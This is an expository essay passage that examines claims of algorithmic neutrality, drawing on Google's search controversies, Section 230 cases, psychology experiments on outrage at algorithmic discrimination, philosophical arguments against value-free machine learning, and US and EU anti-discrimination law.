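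Companies also say that their systems are not given data on race, gender or religion. This is often true, and it prevents a system from penalising people for the label itself, but the system can still rely on proxies such as surnames, dialect or the name of a college. Pagan and colleagues found that hiding authors' identities from language models did not make the models' choice of posts neutral. Not collecting demographic data also makes bias harder to find, because a company that does not know which applicants are Black cannot check how its system treats them.

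A third claim is that everyone faces the same rule. Applying one rule to everyone prevents favouritism and makes decisions predictable, but the rule itself can still be bad. St George's applied the same formula to every applicant, and that formula penalised non-European names. Facebook's rules on protected categories treated all races alike and still left Black children unprotected.

### Google's answer in 2004

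In the spring of 2004, the top Google result for "Jew" was an antisemitic site called Jew Watch. Snopes reports that Google spokesman David Krane called the result offensive but said that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) quotes a company representative as saying that results "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web". Google left the site in place and posted a notice headed "Offensive Search Results". According to *GOOGLING JEW, CHRISTIAN, MUSLIM* (cmackie, 2004), Google apologised in the notice and said its team was "disturbed" too.

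Google was right that the ranking was not its opinion of Jews, but the ranking did not reflect the web's opinion either. *"Jew" in Wikipedia*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, explains that Google also considered how prominently a site used the search term, and that the singular "Jew" is relatively uncommon. A hate site that used the word prominently therefore had an advantage, however few people agreed with it.

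The claim that Google could not act was even weaker. Google already removed illegal pages, and Krane promised to alert the engineers, who could refine the algorithm, as J. Weekly reports. Google later wrote an algorithm to limit "Googlebombs", pranks that push a page to the top for an unrelated phrase. In a statement quoted by Techdirt (2020), the company said it did so because more and more people took the results for Google's opinion. In 2016 it removed "are Jews evil" from its suggested searches, but a spokesperson still called its results "a reflection of the content across the web". The Forward's *Google Yanks 'Are Jews Evil?' Search Suggestion* notes that "are Muslims bad" was still among the suggestions.

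A search company has good reasons not to edit results by hand. A change to the algorithm can fix many searches at once, and editing single results invites governments and pressure groups to ask for more. The law professor James Grimmelmann, whom Phillips-Brown quotes, adds that some users want antisemitic pages and that telling people what they should see intrudes on their autonomy. These reasons support a policy against manual edits, but Google still produces the ranking. Noble objects in *Algorithms of Oppression* that treating search as a mirror of users' beliefs takes attention away from the search engine.

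The claim that these systems are mirrors fits recommenders badly, because users' clicks depend partly on what the system showed them before. It fits Google's AI Overviews even less, because Google's own model writes the text. Capoccia (2026) reported on 28 August in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that some answers about being alone with people of certain origins were still biased after Google said it had solved the problem.

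### Platforms as conduits

Platforms have often claimed to be like a telephone company, which carries calls without choosing among them and is not blamed for what callers say. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post.

The Supreme Court heard a challenge to platforms' protection under Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), which concerned YouTube's recommendations of videos by the Islamic State (ISIS). At the hearing, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that an algorithm is neutral if it shows ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS in the same way that it shows pilaf recipes to people interested in pilaf. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a company would be colluding with ISIS if it designed an algorithm to help the group recruit. The Court resolved the case without deciding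 what Section 230 covers. Politicians sometimes say that a platform must be neutral to keep the protection, but the law contains no such condition.

As the conduit claim says, a platform does not write its users' posts and cannot read them all. But its feed selects and orders posts, which a telephone line does not do, and companies say so when it helps them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), their trade associations argued that the Constitution protects compiling a feed as speech, and a majority of the Supreme Court largely agreed. Weeks later, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to TikTok, which had recommended a video of a deadly "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company.

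### Legal and commercial reasons

American discrimination law often depends on intent, so a company accused of rejecting an applicant because of her race can defend itself by saying its software never saw her race. Platforms can similarly defend themselves over harmful posts by claiming to be only conduits for what users post.

Claims of neutrality also help companies ask the public to trust systems it can't inspect. Companies keep their ranking formulas secret from competitors and from people who would game them. Courts have sometimes accepted such secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its makers kept the weights secret.

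Neutrality also helps a company sell to everyone. A platform that seems to take sides may lose users and advertisers on the other side. Facebook's executives worried partly about this when they considered ranking hate speech by harm. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Twitter had to be politically neutral to "deserve public trust". Trust in AI is now low. *Survey Finds Americans See AI as Comparable to Humans* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 9% think it does more good than harm.

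These motives are inferred from what companies stand to gain. People with such motives can still sincerely believe the systems are neutral, and the interviews at Facebook suggest that many employees did.

### Less outrage at a program

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested whether people judge a program less harshly than a person. Participants read about an invented company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and the stories were otherwise the same. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a set of statements. The table shows the average ratings. Those for outrage come from a second, larger study.

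| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| It or the person discriminated | 80 | 89 |
| It or the person was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice was the motive | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |

Most participants agreed that the algorithm had discriminated, but they were less angry about it. The difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in anger. People were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm was at fault.

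The second study began with 240 participants, and the difference in outrage was not significant. The researchers then added more participants, which can make a chance difference look significant. But they had registered this step in advance, and five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination gave the same result. The effect was smallest (0.26 standard deviations) in the largest of these, which had about 1,500 participants in the United Kingdom.

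Being less angry at software is reasonable, because software has no motives, but that doesn't excuse the company that chose, tested and profited from it. People seem able to connect the software to the company when someone points it out. They were angrier when they learned that the programmers were men at a company known for sexism. But Norwegian technology workers who reported knowing more about AI were less outraged by algorithmic discrimination.

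*Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people are less likely to see bias when an algorithm's decisions produce a disparity, because they expect algorithms to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups shared this expectation. It made people more willing to endorse the stereotypes behind the discrimination and less willing to act against it. If people believe a judge is fair, and the judge rejects most applicants from one group, they will probably conclude that something is wrong with the applicants. This resembles the process Gramsci described, in which people accept an unequal arrangement as common sense.

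*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a 2022 conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, reports the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The abstract does not explain the difference. The findings may depend on the scenario participants are given, or public opinion may have changed after years of news about biased software.

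People can have sound reasons for preferring algorithms. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, point out that women often face bias in human decisions and may turn to an algorithm in the hope of fairer treatment. Whether the algorithm is fairer depends on the program and the people it replaces.

### Seeing AI as white

People may also trust AI partly because they see it as having a race. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026), published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, examines this. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. The researchers asked 459 Americans, divided equally among white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, which racial group they associated with six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and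 a self-driving car. On average, participants chose "White" for 72% of them.

Giving people a list of races pushes them to pick one, so another 465 people answered in their own words. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were "White". That is about 53% of all answers, still a majority, although the question had mentioned race. The pattern held regardless of the participant's race.

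People who associated AI with whiteness trusted its recommendations more. Participants also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from white or unspecified people. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that whiteness is an unstated default and that people link it with intelligence and technical skill. If so, part of AI's apparent neutrality is a hegemonic stereotype. But the link with trust could have other causes, such as a generally favourable view of technology.

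Results are less consistent in studies of machines with a visible race. UGA Today's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* describes a study in which people rated Black bots as more competent than white or Asian ones. Scientific American reports that researchers still disagree about whether people see robots as having a race.

### Can learning from data be free of values?

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023) that machine learning cannot be value-free. Many people accept that values affect the data a developer collects and the decisions someone makes with the output, but think of the learning in between as purely technical. Johnson applies two older arguments from the philosophy of science to that middle step.

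Data alone never determine which rule a program should learn. Suppose every successful engineer in a company's records is a man with a degree, and the records include no women with degrees. The rules "people with degrees succeed" and "men with degrees succeed" then fit the records equally well. People have to build in a way for the program to choose between such rules, for example by favoring the simpler one or the one closest to past cases.

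The other argument concerns the cost of mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a post is abusive, *W* the harm of removing an acceptable post and *M* the harm of leaving an abusive one up, then removal does less expected harm when

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for removal is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. Even perfectly accurate probabilities do not determine *W* and *M*, the harms assigned to these two mistakes. A developer could report only the probability *p* and let someone else set the threshold, but would still have chosen the target and the learning method. Johnson reads the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement of this kind, about which errors matter rather than about the arithmetic.

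Phillips-Brown asks what neutrality would have to mean to be possible. On his definition, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. A search engine aims at relevance, so its owner's profits should not affect the ranking. But relevance has several dimensions, such as how closely a page matches the topic and how well known its subject is. In an invented example, page A scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, while page B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B ranks higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. If closeness to the topic counts for 70%, A ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.59. The aim of relevance does not determine which weights are right, so they have to be chosen on some other basis.

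One reply is that the user's purpose settles the weights. Phillips-Brown agrees that it sometimes does, but a curious child who searches for "hurricanes" has no particular purpose. Another reply is to choose at random. He responds with the example of a newspaper that can interview one person from a group of two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, it has a two-in-three chance of choosing a Republican. If it draws the party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat is twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. The editor has to decide before drawing whether to give equal chances to the parties or to the individuals.

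Some complaints about bias can still be justified. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that break ties from values that override the system's aim. Tie-breaking is unavoidable, but Google did not have to rank its own shopping service above more relevant competitors, and the European Union fined it €2.42 billion for doing so. Phillips-Brown also thinks a company can keep out one kind of value, such as its owner's politics, but he considers this "local neutrality" limited. A search engine that gives a lot of weight to fame will rank a little-known political party low even if nobody meant to hurt it. Similarly, a hiring program that gives a lot of weight to unbroken experience puts people who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage.

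Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is "a false ideal and a faulty shield", and that people should argue about which values a system uses. His argument relies on the claim that no single weighting is correct, which some philosophers dispute. It also does not show how much the choice of weighting matters in a given case. Some weights may only reorder near-equals, while others exclude a whole group, and an audit is the only way to find out which.

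### The case for algorithms

The strongest case for algorithms is that they are easier to investigate than people, which does not require them to be neutral. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make this comparison in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects an applicant can give any reason afterwards and may not know the real one, whereas a developer has to write down what the program should predict and from which data. An investigator can then change one input and run the program again, or train a new version with a different target.

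Mullainathan worked on both the résumé experiment and the study of the health care program. The résumé experiment used thousands of invented applications but could not show why employers preferred white-sounding names, while the health care study used existing records to find the cause of the gap. Changing the program's target was also much easier than retraining a company's managers would be.

Kleinberg and colleagues also reject the idea that a fair program must be blind to traits such as race. If references understate the ability of Black applicants, for example, a model can learn to correct for this only if its data include applicants' race.

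The paper stresses that this advantage depends on rules that make developers keep and disclose the relevant records. An investigator needs the training data, the target, the list of possible inputs, a way to run the program, and the race or gender of the people it scored. Outsiders seldom have this access. Bommasani and colleagues had much of it for pymetrics, but the consultants who checked Meta's advertising system had to rely on the company's totals. Language models are even harder to inspect, and attempts to fix them have sometimes only hidden the problem. The argument is therefore convincing for scoring programs with open records, but for secret ones it mainly supports opening the records.

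### Neutrality in American and European law

American governments and courts have long used the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that disadvantages a group without good reason can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The doctrine suits software well because it depends on results, not motives. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The order makes it government policy that equal treatment means judging individuals by the same standard.

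The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute, so private applicants can still sue, as they have in the case against Workday. Because software has no intent, people who have to prove intentional discrimination instead will find it difficult.

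A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It cites Gemini's pictures that showed historical figures as the wrong race. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Both orders still seem to be in force.

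The July order's criticism of Gemini has merit, since Gemini's pictures were false. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that models should not incorporate, although social scientists study both empirically. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the order calls for local neutrality, and the government decides which ideas count as ideology. The order applies only to federal purchases, although a company may prefer to maintain one version of its model for all customers.

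The public is divided along similar lines. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that favour marginalised groups as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The disagreement came partly from different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

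European Union data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and religion. This protects people from governments and companies that might misuse such data, but it also makes it harder for well-meaning developers to check their systems for bias. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. They may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete them afterwards.

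An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for hiring software, including the duty to examine training data for bias, until December 2027. Gender is not a specially protected kind of data, so European companies can already check for bias against women much more easily than for bias against Muslims or Roma.
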